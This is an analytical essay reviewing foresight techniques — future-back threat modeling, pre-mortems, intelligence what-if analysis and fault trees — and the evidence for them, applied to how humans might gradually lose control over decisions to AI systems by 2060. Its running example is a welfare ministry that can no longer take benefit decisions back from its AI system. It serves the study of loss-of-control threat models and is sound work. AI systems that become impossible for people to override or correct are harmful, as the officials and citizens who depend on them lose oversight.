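Cybersecurity specialists have more practice at imagining harm. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (Vu, 2026) proposes a way to work backward from it. The analyst starts with a plausible future business loss, lists the safety assumptions that make the loss look under control today, and tests those assumptions.

In Vu's example, a financial technology company assumes that the outside software it builds on will remain trustworthy. The analyst rates this assumption as fragile and looks for early signs that it is failing, such as changes to the code from unknown contributors. The analyst then turns the assumption into a testable statement that a given system should stay secure under a given future condition if the assumption holds. Evidence from tests, simulated attacks and monitoring supports, refines or contradicts it.

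Working with assumptions instead of complete stories partly solves the problem of multiple pathways. One false assumption can open several routes to the same loss, and a company can test it without knowing which route an attacker would take. But the analyst still chooses which assumptions to list, and Vu accepts that the framework can't guarantee an unbiased choice.

Vu tested the approach on one case, using a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what attackers do to it. The decoy imitated the control interface of FortiWeb, a product that protects websites. It received requests that matched a known attack, which supported the idea that attackers would probe an interface left open to the internet. Vu notes that the requests could have come from routine automated scanning, and that the test couldn't show that anyone would break into a real interface because this one was fake. Vu also says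 the case does not validate the framework as a whole.

The test is also limited as evidence about reasoning from the future, because an analyst who had read the news could have set up the same decoy. A security company had publicly reported attacks using this flaw on 13 November 2025, and the decoy's published logs date from 19 November.

The idea of testing assumptions carries over to human disempowerment better than the honeypot does. Many people presumably assume that a new government could replace an AI system that its predecessor relied on for budget advice. A finance ministry could test this by having its officials prepare one budget without the system. But the ministry would learn only about its own staff in that year. It couldn't run a decoy country for 30 years to see whether the people there lost their influence. Vu treats a test that can't be observed properly as inconclusive,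 and by that standard most assumptions in a story about 2060 would remain untested.

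## The pre-mortem and the evidence for prospective hindsight

A pre-mortem also starts from an imagined loss, but the loss is the failure of one plan, usually explained by the people about to carry it out. They use prospective hindsight, explaining a future event as though it had already happened. Controlled experiments comparing the pre-mortem with other techniques provide some evidence on whether imagining a failure helps people find its causes.

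### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007) sets out the steps of a pre-mortem in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a short article for managers. Suppose a welfare ministry plans to have an AI system decide benefit claims, and eight officials are working on the project.

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan, so that everyone will be explaining the failure of the same thing.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In an ordinary critique the leader would ask what might go wrong. Here the question is what did go wrong.
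3. For a few minutes, each official works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves. One writes that the old claims database was full of errors, and another that the minister lost interest after an election.
4. Starting with the project manager, each official reads out one reason. They keep going round the table until the leader has recorded every reason.
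5. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan, for example by correcting the database first.

Contractors at US nuclear sites have refined the pre-mortem, as described in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 review by their association, EFCOG. Their facilitators describe a failure so bad that former colleagues avoid eye contact in the street. The team then writes down reasons for the failure in silence, which can take 20 minutes and ends when fewer than a fifth of them are still writing. Teams can invite a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. Each person reads out only one reason per turn because the first speaker might otherwise use up everyone else's.

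### Why it might work

Klein's main explanation is that the exercise makes dissent safe. People who doubt a plan often say nothing during planning. Once the leader tells the team to assume the project has failed, their task is to find its faults, and colleagues value someone who raises a problem nobody else has mentioned.

In one session that Klein describes, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some laptops used in the field and would take hours to run. The developers had already created a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

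McDermott noticed the same reluctance in herself at a class Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments. McDermott had spotted some oddities in the order of events but explained them away. No one commented, which turned out to be part of the lesson.

The other explanation is that people search for causes better when they take the failure as given. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) review ways to correct errors of judgment in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*. They write that people who think about a past failure, even an imaginary one, tend to notice causal paths that they miss when they look ahead. They suggest that someone buying a house in 2015 could imagine that it is worth less in 2035 than they paid, and ask why.

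People overlook a lot even when they aren't holding anything back. Soll and colleagues describe an experiment in which business students listed the objectives that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship. When the students later saw a master list, they ticked 15 on average, but had listed only about half of those themselves.

If the pre-mortem works by giving people permission to dissent, it brings out what those in the room already know and should do little for someone working alone. If it improves the search for causes, it could also help a single analyst writing about 2060. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, had 43 students evaluate a university's plan to make people change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Some did the pre-mortem alone and others discussed it in groups. Confidence in the plan did not differ measurably between the two conditions,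 which fits the search explanation a little better. But a sample of 43 can easily miss a real difference, and these students had no manager to offend, so they may not have been holding back much dissent.

### More reasons, and the 30% figure

Klein's article cites only one piece of research, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

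Collins describes the result differently and points out the discrepancy. According to Collins, people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

Suppose one official lists 10 reasons the benefits project might fail, and 4 of them really would make it fail. Another official, who has been through steps 1 to 3 above, lists 13 reasons, which is 30% more. If the second list has only the same 4 correct reasons, the second official is no better at identifying causes, and the share of correct reasons is 31% instead of 40%. If the additional reasons are as good as the others, the second list has about 5 correct ones. The number of reasons doesn't show which is the case.

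The figure has also changed as people have repeated it. EFCOG cites Klein's article for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks, which presents an approximate result as a maximum and replaces reasons with risks. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, a note on national security planning, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) claim only that people generally find it easier to develop plausible reasons for an event if they imagine it has already occurred. This is much closer to what Collins describes.

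It is less clear which part of the instruction helps. Unlike "the project may fail", "the project has failed" presents the failure as both certain and past. Soll and colleagues emphasise looking back. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, who tested the pre-mortem in 2010, credit certainty, together with the focus on reasons for failure. An experiment could separate the effects of certainty and looking back by also asking people about a failure that will certainly happen and one that may already have happened.

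This matters for studying human disempowerment. If certainty is what helps, an analyst doesn't need to pretend to be a historian in 2060, and the prompt "people will lose their influence; explain why" should work just as well. But the analyst would then get the extra reasons by setting aside the question of whether disempowerment will happen.

### Better reasons

The best evidence that a pre-mortem improves the quality of reasons comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. According to *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), a business-school project that reviews the trials, the participants came from government and the defence industry, and 51 used the pre-mortem while 50 brainstormed.

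The experimenters randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the techniques. Every team then received the same plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. (A proximity fuse sets off the explosive near the target, without a hit.) The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

A panel of senior faculty members scored the results in a blind review, counting a risk as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Pre-mortem teams came up with significantly more quality risks, and their changes to the plan were more effective. The scenario was based on a real project in which people had missed surprising and potentially catastrophic risks, and pre-mortem teams were also better at naming those.

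This last finding comes closest of any about the pre-mortem to showing that it can uncover real causes, because the panel had a record of what went wrong. The test was still fairly small, because the panel scored teams, not individuals. The 101 people formed roughly 20 teams of four to six, or about 10 teams for each technique, and all of them worked on one torpedo. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem was superior to brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

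An earlier experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) supports the same conclusion. Dickinson reports that they asked 111 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm to identify fraud risks, and that those who did a pre-mortem came up with more and better risks than those who brainstormed.

The evidence from routine use is harder to interpret. EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at Savannah River, a US nuclear site. The sessions took about three hours on average and produced 1,232 risks in total, ranging from 11 to 60 per session. Project teams then added risks from a later activity-by-activity review of each project. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the projects' risk registers, 313 (74%) had come from the pre-mortems.

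EFCOG concludes that the pre-mortem is far more efficient than other techniques. But the pre-mortem always came first, and a team will probably find the obvious risks with whichever technique it uses first, leaving the harder ones for the second. The reviewers also found that the mix of major, moderate and low risks was similar for the two techniques, so the pre-mortem doesn't seem to have been especially good at finding the dangerous ones. They judged effectiveness by these grades and by the share of risks that teams found later, and neither measure depends on whether a risk came true.

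### Lower confidence

The most consistent finding is that a pre-mortem makes people less confident in a plan. In the 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students evaluate a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The students did a pre-mortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a general critique, or were in a control group. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

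Klein was testing his own invention in that study, but others have found the same effect. In another experiment by Keysor and colleagues, 53 students judged the password plan after imagining that it had failed, imagining that it had succeeded, or doing an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the other two groups, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.81). Imagining success made no measurable difference compared with the unrelated task.

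In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran three larger studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal, or tried to solve anagrams. Depending on the study, the researchers compared a pre-mortem with imagining a good outcome, imagining an outcome that could be good or bad, or doing nothing. The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome.

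Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, as they often are. Soll and colleagues cite a study in which chief financial officers forecast stock market returns over nine years and gave ranges they were 80% sure of. The actual return fell inside the range only 33% of the time. But the students who evaluated the flu plan judged it on paper, with no success rate to compare their confidence with, so the experiment shows that they became less confident but not that their confidence became more accurate. Soll and colleagues say that prospective hindsight should "in principle" dampen excessive optimism but that it needs more research.

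There may also be a simpler reason for the drop. An outcome seems more likely to people after they have explained how it could happen, which psychologists call the explanation effect. Someone who has just written down five reasons for a failure may therefore find failure more believable, whether or not the reasons are any good. This could help a project team that is too attached to its plan, but it is a problem for an analyst of human disempowerment, who has no such plan and may just end up thinking disaster more likely.

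Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students who listed reasons they might do poorly in an upcoming exam became less overconfident and less prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a replication attempt that found neither effect. The replication did not test the pre-mortem directly, because the students considered that they might fail and did not assume that they had. If the pre-mortem works because people treat failure as certain, the failed replication has little bearing on it. But it is a reason for caution about any result in this area that rests on one experiment.

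### Better results

There is much less evidence that people perform better after doing a pre-mortem. In the most direct test, reported in *Premortem light* (2016), 48 members of Michigan Tech's ROTC, a training programme for future military officers, completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short version of the pre-mortem on half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans on the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and made significantly fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

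Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017) tried the pre-mortem with 187 undergraduates in six classes. Dickinson reports that the student teams became better at seeing other people's perspectives, kept that gain all semester, and took steps to improve their results.

Gandhi and colleagues found no such change in behaviour. Participants who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely than the others to use an opportunity to improve their results, for example by doing more research or updating a prediction. The difference may have to do with the setting. Luth's students worked in teams on courses that mattered to them, while Gandhi and colleagues recruited individuals online.

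Gandhi and colleagues also found that participants gave a larger share of reasons outside their own control, such as the weather or bad luck, when explaining an imagined failure than when explaining an imagined success. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, and it is common after real failures. Some of these explanations were presumably accurate, since someone who predicts a basketball result has no control over the game. Such explanations are harder to justify for a health goal, where skill and effort matter more. A team that blames its imagined failure on bad luck will be left less confident and with nothing to change.

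### From a project to a society

Miller and Rosenblum have used the pre-mortem on plans larger than a single project. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. In a couple of dozen reviews, the team and its sponsors always learned something new from a pre-mortem. Miller and Rosenblum also see three dangers in using pre-mortems in government. Internal opponents may use the list of flaws to attack the strategy, news of the exercise may leak to the press or Congress, and participants may weaken the strategy by trying to remove every risk.

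They therefore hold pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group, and keep no written record. This may well encourage honesty, but without a record nobody can check later which reasons proved right. The private format is also an awkward model for thinking about how a whole society could lose its influence, because it excludes most of the people concerned.

A defence strategy at least has someone in charge who can change it. Human disempowerment could come about through plans that succeed, and it would not be the failure of any single plan. Suppose the welfare ministry holds its pre-mortem, corrects the claims database, and gets an AI system that works well. Over the next 15 years, the officials who know how to judge a claim retire, and the ministry sees no need to replace them. A new government then wants to change who receives benefits and finds that nobody in the ministry can alter the system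 or do without it. None of the eight officials listed this outcome in the pre-mortem, because their task was to explain why the project failed.

A society could hold a careful pre-mortem for each of its AI projects and still become disempowered, perhaps sooner, because the projects would work better and people would hand over more to them. Having the team consider a longer period would help only a little. EFCOG recommends that the briefing cover the first phase of operation as well as design and construction, but in the ministry's case the trouble begins years later.

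The ministry could change the announcement. The leader might say that it is 2045, the system has been a great success, and the ministry can't take the decisions back from it. This keeps the features that make a pre-mortem work, including a specific plan and a team that knows it well. It is probably the most promising way to use the method on this problem, but it would still cover only one ministry, not how its handover combines with those in other ministries, companies and schools.

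A group that tries to explain the disempowerment of a whole society has no project manager to give its list to. In one of Klein's examples, someone pointed out that there had been too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, and the manager quickly changed the plan. If technology companies, regulators and voters' groups met to explain how people lost their influence by 2060, and behaved like the participants in Gandhi and colleagues' studies, the companies would blame weak regulation, the regulators would blame foreign competition, and the voters would blame the companies.

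Each group might have a point, since none of them controls the others. But an account of disempowerment is most useful when it identifies decision points, moments when an identifiable actor could have chosen differently. In this meeting, the groups would probably list many decisions that belong to somebody else. Asking each group to include at least two of its own would be an easy improvement.

The participants would also know less than a project team does. The silent member of the software team knew about the laptops, and the participants in Gallop and Bischoff's experiment had years of experience with programmes like the one they were judging, but nobody has experience of 2060. Permission to dissent could still bring out useful facts about the present, for example if a civil servant admits that colleagues already approve machine recommendations without reading them. But the participants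 would have only their own expectations to judge where that leads over 30 years.

A language model could suggest reasons for failure that the participants hadn't thought of. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with those GPT-4 generated for the same plan, as a first step toward combining the two. The fear of speaking up that Klein describes doesn't apply to a model in the same way, because it has no career to protect. But a model trained on published accounts of human disempowerment may largely repeat them when asked how it came about. If an analyst who has read the same accounts gives the same reasons, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

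Finally, a project team soon finds out whether its worries were justified. The ROTC teams presumably knew within minutes, and the welfare ministry would hear about wrong payments within months. Klein says that a pre-mortem also makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble. Dickinson proposes repeating the pre-mortem halfway through a project, because Gersick (1988) followed eight task forces and found that they changed their way of working around the midpoint and were hard to influence afterwards.

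Gradual disempowerment has no deadline, so nobody could say when the halfway point had arrived. Early signs would also be hard to interpret. If officials rely more on AI advice in 2035, people who have spent an afternoon explaining how humans lost control will be quick to see this as the beginning, though it may not be evidence of that.

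## What-if analysis in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts often have to warn about events that their colleagues consider unlikely, and what-if analysis is one way to do it. Like a pre-mortem, it assumes the outcome has happened, but it ends with a list of signs to watch for. Such a list would be useful to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment.

### Structured analytic techniques

What-if analysis is one of the structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that make analysts set out their assumptions and reasoning so that anyone can question them. Much of the case for these techniques comes from Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. In *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer (1999) argues that major intelligence failures usually happen because analysts misread or ignore the information they have. In 1973, for example, Israeli analysts believed that the Arab states would not attack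 until they had enough air power. In 1998, American experts assumed that fear of US sanctions would stop India from testing nuclear weapons.

According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the techniques were largely optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which critics blamed partly on intelligence failures. A 2004 law then required US agencies to use them. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes the main techniques and classes what-if analysis as contrarian, meaning it is intended to challenge the prevailing view. A companion volume from the Defense Intelligence Agency, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), calls the techniques the "best first line of defense" against bias.

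### The steps, applied to Yugoslavia

In October 1990, US intelligence agencies predicted that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and would probably dissolve within two. They made the forecast in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990), a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint judgement. They also thought a full-scale war between the republics was unlikely, partly because they expected an uprising in Kosovo to keep Serbia's forces busy. Yugoslavia did break up, but war reached Slovenia and Croatia within a year.

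Analysts could have examined the second judgement with a what-if analysis, roughly as follows.

1. Assume that the event has happened. It is December 1991, and Serb forces are fighting in Croatia.
2. Choose one or more triggers that could have started it, such as the death of a leader or an economic shock. Here, Croatia declares independence and its Serb minority rises up.
3. Build the chain of argument backward. Heuer recommends asking what must have happened six months or a year before the event, then six months or a year before that, until the analyst reaches the present. To send troops to Croatia in late 1991, Serbia must have had them to spare that summer, so Kosovo must have stayed fairly quiet in the spring.
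4. Look for other pathways. Fighting could also have started in Bosnia, which the agencies themselves considered the republic most likely to see large-scale violence between Serbs and Croats.
5. List observable indicators for each pathway. Troops leave Kosovo, Serb villages in Croatia form armed groups, and the republics' own militias take over army depots.
6. Check the indicators regularly and revise the original judgement if they start to appear.

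The third step would have drawn attention to Kosovo. In *Unheeded Warning of War*, a study for the CIA, Treverton and Miles (2015) say the estimate's main error was about Kosovo. The agencies expected violence there, but it did not break out. This left Serbia freer to fight elsewhere, and civil war came sooner than they had predicted. But this chain is easy to write in hindsight. An analyst in 1990 might instead have imagined Serbia crushing a revolt in Kosovo and then turning on Croatia, and would have watched for the wrong signs.

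The sixth step is also harder than it looks, because a list of indicators is of little use to analysts who explain away each one. Heuer describes Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five attacks that intelligence agencies failed to foresee. Whenever reports of preparations for an attack conflicted with the analysts' broad assumptions about the enemy, the analysts relied on their assumptions.

The actual estimate contained a short what-if analysis, which the CIA's primer reprints as an example. It described how Yugoslavia might survive, because by then survival was the unlikely outcome. The scenario began with Serbs and Croats agreeing to compromise because they remembered the civil war during the Second World War and feared another. The republics would keep their borders and recognise each other's sovereignty. They would share a foreign ministry, a central bank and a seat at the United Nations, and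 a joint command would control all the armed forces, but only in wartime. Each republic could veto decisions of the common authority. Only the Serbs could make such a deal possible, and the agencies thought the decision lay with Slobodan Milosevic, Serbia's leader.

This reads more like a description of the end state than a history of how Yugoslavia reached it, and it has no list of indicators. It was still useful. The analysts thought Yugoslavia had very little chance of muddling through, and a reader could see why from the number of things rival leaders would have had to agree on. The box also preserved a view that the agencies had rejected. According to Treverton and Miles, the first draft of the estimate had concluded that the Yugoslavs would muddle through because collapse was too dark a future for them to allow. The officer in charge found this unpersuasive and gave the job to a new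 drafter.

Officials largely ignored the finished estimate. Some told Treverton and Miles that it gave them nothing to act on, and one State Department official wished it had identified "pressure points". A chain of events written backward can identify such points because it shows where somebody could have acted differently. The officer who commissioned the estimate defended leaving out policy options, arguing that the agencies would probably not have agreed on a longer document.

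### Related techniques

Heuer's example of an event worth thinking about backward is the overthrow of the Saudi monarchy. In a what-if analysis, the analyst assumes the monarchy has fallen and explains how it happened. High-impact/low-probability analysis also deals with an unlikely event, but gives more weight to its consequences, such as what the monarchy's fall would do to oil supplies and US alliances. Policymakers who have never considered the event may need to see those consequences.

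Analysis of competing hypotheses starts from evidence. If satellites show Saudi troops moving toward Riyadh, the analyst lists possible explanations, such as a coup, an exercise or a parade, and looks for the one that the evidence contradicts least. The analyst is trying to work out what is happening, whereas a what-if analysis starts by assuming that a particular event has happened.

Analysts also use the pre-mortem on their own judgements. Analysts who have judged the Saudi monarchy stable imagine that they were wrong and ask where their reasoning failed. The answer may be a bad source or an unexamined assumption, and need not involve a detailed story about Saudi Arabia. Heuer's "crystal ball" exercise falls between what-if analysis and the pre-mortem. The analyst imagines that a perfect source has declared some assumption false, then writes a scenario in which it is. Heuer says that a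 plausible scenario suggests the assumption is open to question. That is a fair reason to look again, but a good writer can produce a plausible scenario against almost any assumption, including true ones.

### How well the techniques have held up in tests

Mandel and colleagues write that intelligence agencies have adopted most of their structured analytic techniques because the techniques look sensible and seem better than nothing. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND report, found through interviews that no agency routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis.

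The RAND researchers also read 63 intelligence documents from 2013 and 2014, and 18 of them showed signs of at least one technique. These generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, most of which assumed that current trends would continue. One of the 18 came from a what-if exercise involving several agencies. The participants assumed that a bad event had occurred and examined its possible catalysts, timing, perpetrators, targets and methods. In line with the method, they did not estimate how likely the event was, but Artner and colleagues thought the document gave strong warning that it could happen.

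This is modest evidence for the techniques. The researchers knew which documents used them and did not check whether the judgements proved correct. The documents that used the techniques also dealt with open questions about the future, where analysts already have more reason to consider several outcomes.

Experiments have given mixed results. Artner and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment by MITRE, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without a professional background in intelligence. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, found in two experiments that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author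 Randolph Pherson reply that agencies don't use scenarios to make predictions.

Mandel and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 British analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to be trained in the technique and use it, while the rest worked as they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a particular language. The man had six of the characteristics and lacked the other six. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem makes the third tribe the most likely, at about 46%.

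The analysts who used the technique were better at judging which characteristics were informative, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the control group, and less consistent with one another. The scoring may partly explain this. Analysts rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis from −2 to 2, then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues compare a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 with another rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the second ranks higher although almost nothing supports it. The technique also doesn't make analysts account for prior probabilities.

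Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to fit the rules of probability, for example by making them add up to 100% across the four tribes, and then combined different analysts' figures. This reduced the average error by 61%.

The result is limited because the task had an exact answer, the analysts were new to the job, and they worked alone, although defenders say many of the techniques are meant for groups. It is also weak evidence about what-if analysis, which has no scoring system, although a what-if analyst can neglect prior probabilities just as easily.

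Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, question two psychological assumptions behind the techniques. The first is that biases run in only one direction. A technique that makes overconfident analysts less sure of themselves can also leave them underconfident, and analysts usually get no instruction on when to stop. The second is that people judge more reliably when they break a problem into small parts. Each part requires its own judgement, so the results may vary more between analysts.

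What-if analysis helps analysts avoid dismissing unlikely events too quickly, but it has no safeguard against taking them too seriously. The analyst also has to choose a trigger, a chain of events and a set of indicators, so two people who start from the same event may end up watching for quite different things.

### The case for a record

Defenders of structured techniques also cite benefits other than accuracy. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson says the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning clearer and easier to defend. Even if they improve accuracy only a little, they leave a record that reviewers can compare with later events, as the UK Cabinet Office does in its formal reviews. Heuer and Pherson likewise note, in passages collected in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), that each technique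 leaves a trail for others to follow. Artner and colleagues compare an analyst to a football scout, whose job is to help the coach prepare for an opponent, not to predict the score.

This is a good reason to write things down, but only if somebody goes back to read them. Reviewers also need something definite to check. Some of the indicators that Artner and colleagues found were too general to detect or measure easily, and several documents didn't explain how their scenarios were developed. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends bringing the techniques and forecasting methods closer together. For what-if analysis, this could mean stating how likely each indicator is to appear by a certain date, so that a reviewer could score the analyst.

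A clear record doesn't make up for ignorance of the subject either. Peter Mattis argues in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, published in War on the Rocks, that generic methods can't replace knowledge of how another country's political system works. In the Yugoslav case, anyone could have followed the six steps, but seeing that Kosovo mattered took some knowledge of the Serbian army.

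### When the event is a slow loss of influence

An analyst could follow the same steps from the assumption that people lost their influence by 2060. The first step carries over well because a civil servant who finds human disempowerment far-fetched can take part without changing their mind, just as an analyst who thinks the Saudi monarchy is safe can still explain how it might fall. The discussion can then turn to how a ministry or a bank would lose control of its decisions, which the people who work there know something about.

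Triggers carry over less well, because a coup usually has a beginning, but a loss of influence through many small handovers may not. An analyst who has to name a trigger will probably pick a crisis, such as a recession in 2031 that makes a government dismiss half its tax officials and replace them with an AI system. A crisis may well speed up such a change, but if the government would have done the same in 2036 without a recession, the recession explains only the timing. Looking for a trigger also leads the analyst toward dramatic scenarios, although gradual disempowerment needs no dramatic event. The analyst would do better to ask which conditions had to persist, such as a constant saving from using machines or a law that allowed ministries to stop training staff.

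The chain of argument also becomes very long. Working back from 2060 to 2026 takes 68 of Heuer's six-month steps. Even if each step were 98% likely, the whole chain would be only about 25% likely. Steps of five or ten years would shorten the chain but hide the individual decisions that the analyst wants to find. There is also little reason to trust anyone's judgement over such a period. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, compares even experienced analysts to people "throwing darts" when they forecast change over longer periods.

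Indicators are still possible, but they look different. Someone watching for a coup can record that a tank regiment left its barracks on a Tuesday. Someone watching a slow change has to record levels and compare them over the years. Suppose the welfare ministry from the earlier pre-mortem assumes that by 2045 it can no longer take benefit decisions back from its AI system. It might choose these indicators:

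| Indicator | Worrying change | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who can decide a claim without the system | From 400 to 40 | The ministry can train more when it needs them |
| Share of the system's decisions that officials overturn | From 6% to 0.5% | The system makes fewer mistakes |
| Time needed to carry out a rule change that the minister orders | From 3 months to 18 | The rules have become more complicated |

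The ministry could add a date, for example by calling a review if rule changes take more than a year by 2035, so that a later reviewer has something to check. But the one-year limit is a guess. Artner and colleagues note that indicators are based on historical precedents and so may not signal a sudden break with the past. People watching for a coup can learn from many earlier coups, but the ministry has no earlier case. Officials who know that someone is tracking how often they overturn the system's decisions could overturn one in 20 without thinking about any of them. It may also be hard to tell whether a sign points to disempowerment or to ordinary automation.

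Somebody also has to monitor the indicators for decades. Artner and colleagues warn that a scenario paper has limited value if nobody returns to it, and governments rarely keep a monitoring project going through eight or nine elections. The American analysts who followed Yugoslavia also had the advantage of living elsewhere, so the collapse of its institutions didn't affect their own. An office that monitors human disempowerment would be part of the society it was watching. By 2045 it might rely on AI systems to gather and interpret the figures, and its staff might approve the annual report without reading it. A few indicators should therefore be simple enough for people to measure by hand. For example, the office could ask welfare ministry officials to decide 100 claims on paper and count how many they can finish.

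## Fault trees and the decomposition of a final outcome

The welfare ministry's list of indicators doesn't show how the changes on it would combine. The ministry could lose every official who can decide a claim by hand and still control its benefits policy, as long as someone could alter the AI system. A fault tree shows these combinations. According to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, an engineer named Watson established the idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1960s, while working on the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile.

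### How a fault tree works

The analyst starts with the top event and asks what would be enough to cause it, then asks the same about each cause. The process stops at basic events, which the analyst chooses not to break down any further. For the ministry, the top event might be that in 2045 it cannot take benefit decisions back from its AI system. Suppose there are three basic events:

- **A:** no officials remain who can decide a claim by hand.
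- **B:** nobody can alter the system.
- **C:** a long contract forbids the ministry to overrule or replace the system.

Logic gates connect the events. An AND gate's output happens only if all of its inputs happen, and an OR gate's output happens if at least one does. A and B belong under an AND gate, because the ministry could change its decisions if it had either capable officials or a system it could alter. C is enough on its own, so it goes directly into an OR gate at the top.

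```
The ministry cannot take decisions back
  OR
   |-- AND
   |    |-- A: no capable officials
   |    |-- B: nobody can alter the system
   |-- C: the contract forbids it
```

A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event, such as {A, B, C}. A cut set is minimal if it needs every member to cause the top event. The minimal cut sets here are {A, B} and {C}. A minimal cut set with one member is a weak point, because that event alone causes the top event.

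The same tree shows what would keep the ministry safe. *BFL* (2022), which presents a formal language for querying fault trees, describes minimal path sets, the smallest groups of events whose prevention guarantees that the top event won't happen. In this tree they are {A, C} and {B, C}, so the ministry has to refuse the contract and keep either its officials or its ability to alter the system. It can work this out without estimating any probabilities.

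To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst needs one for each basic event. If the events are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of another, the rules are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(X or C) = P(X) + P(C) − P(X) × P(C)

The subtraction corrects for double-counting the cases in which X and C both happen. Suppose A has a probability of 0.3, B of 0.4 and C of 0.05. The AND gate gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the top event has a probability of 0.12 + 0.05 − 0.006 = 0.164.

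A and B are probably not independent. A ministry that saves money by not replacing its officials may well stop paying for software engineers too. Suppose B has a probability of 0.8 once A has happened. The AND gate must use this conditional probability, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of the top event becomes 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.012 = 0.278.

The whole increase comes from the AND gate, whose output has doubled. A and C are as likely as before, and B's overall probability is still 0.4 if its probability is about 0.23 when A hasn't happened. A and B happen together more often. An analyst could therefore estimate the probability of every basic event correctly, wrongly assume independence, and get a total about 40% too low.

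### What the Reactor Safety Study found and missed

The best-known test of fault trees was in nuclear power. In *WASH-1400*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Bartel (2016) traces it back to 1953, when a statistician at General Electric's Hanford site proposed calculating the probability of a reactor disaster from the chain of small malfunctions that would lead to it. Within eight months, the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure.

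In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started the Reactor Safety Study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 50 people worked on the study, which combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from an initial fault and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975. In its press release, it said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that the risk of a fatal injury for someone living nearby was one in five billion per year.

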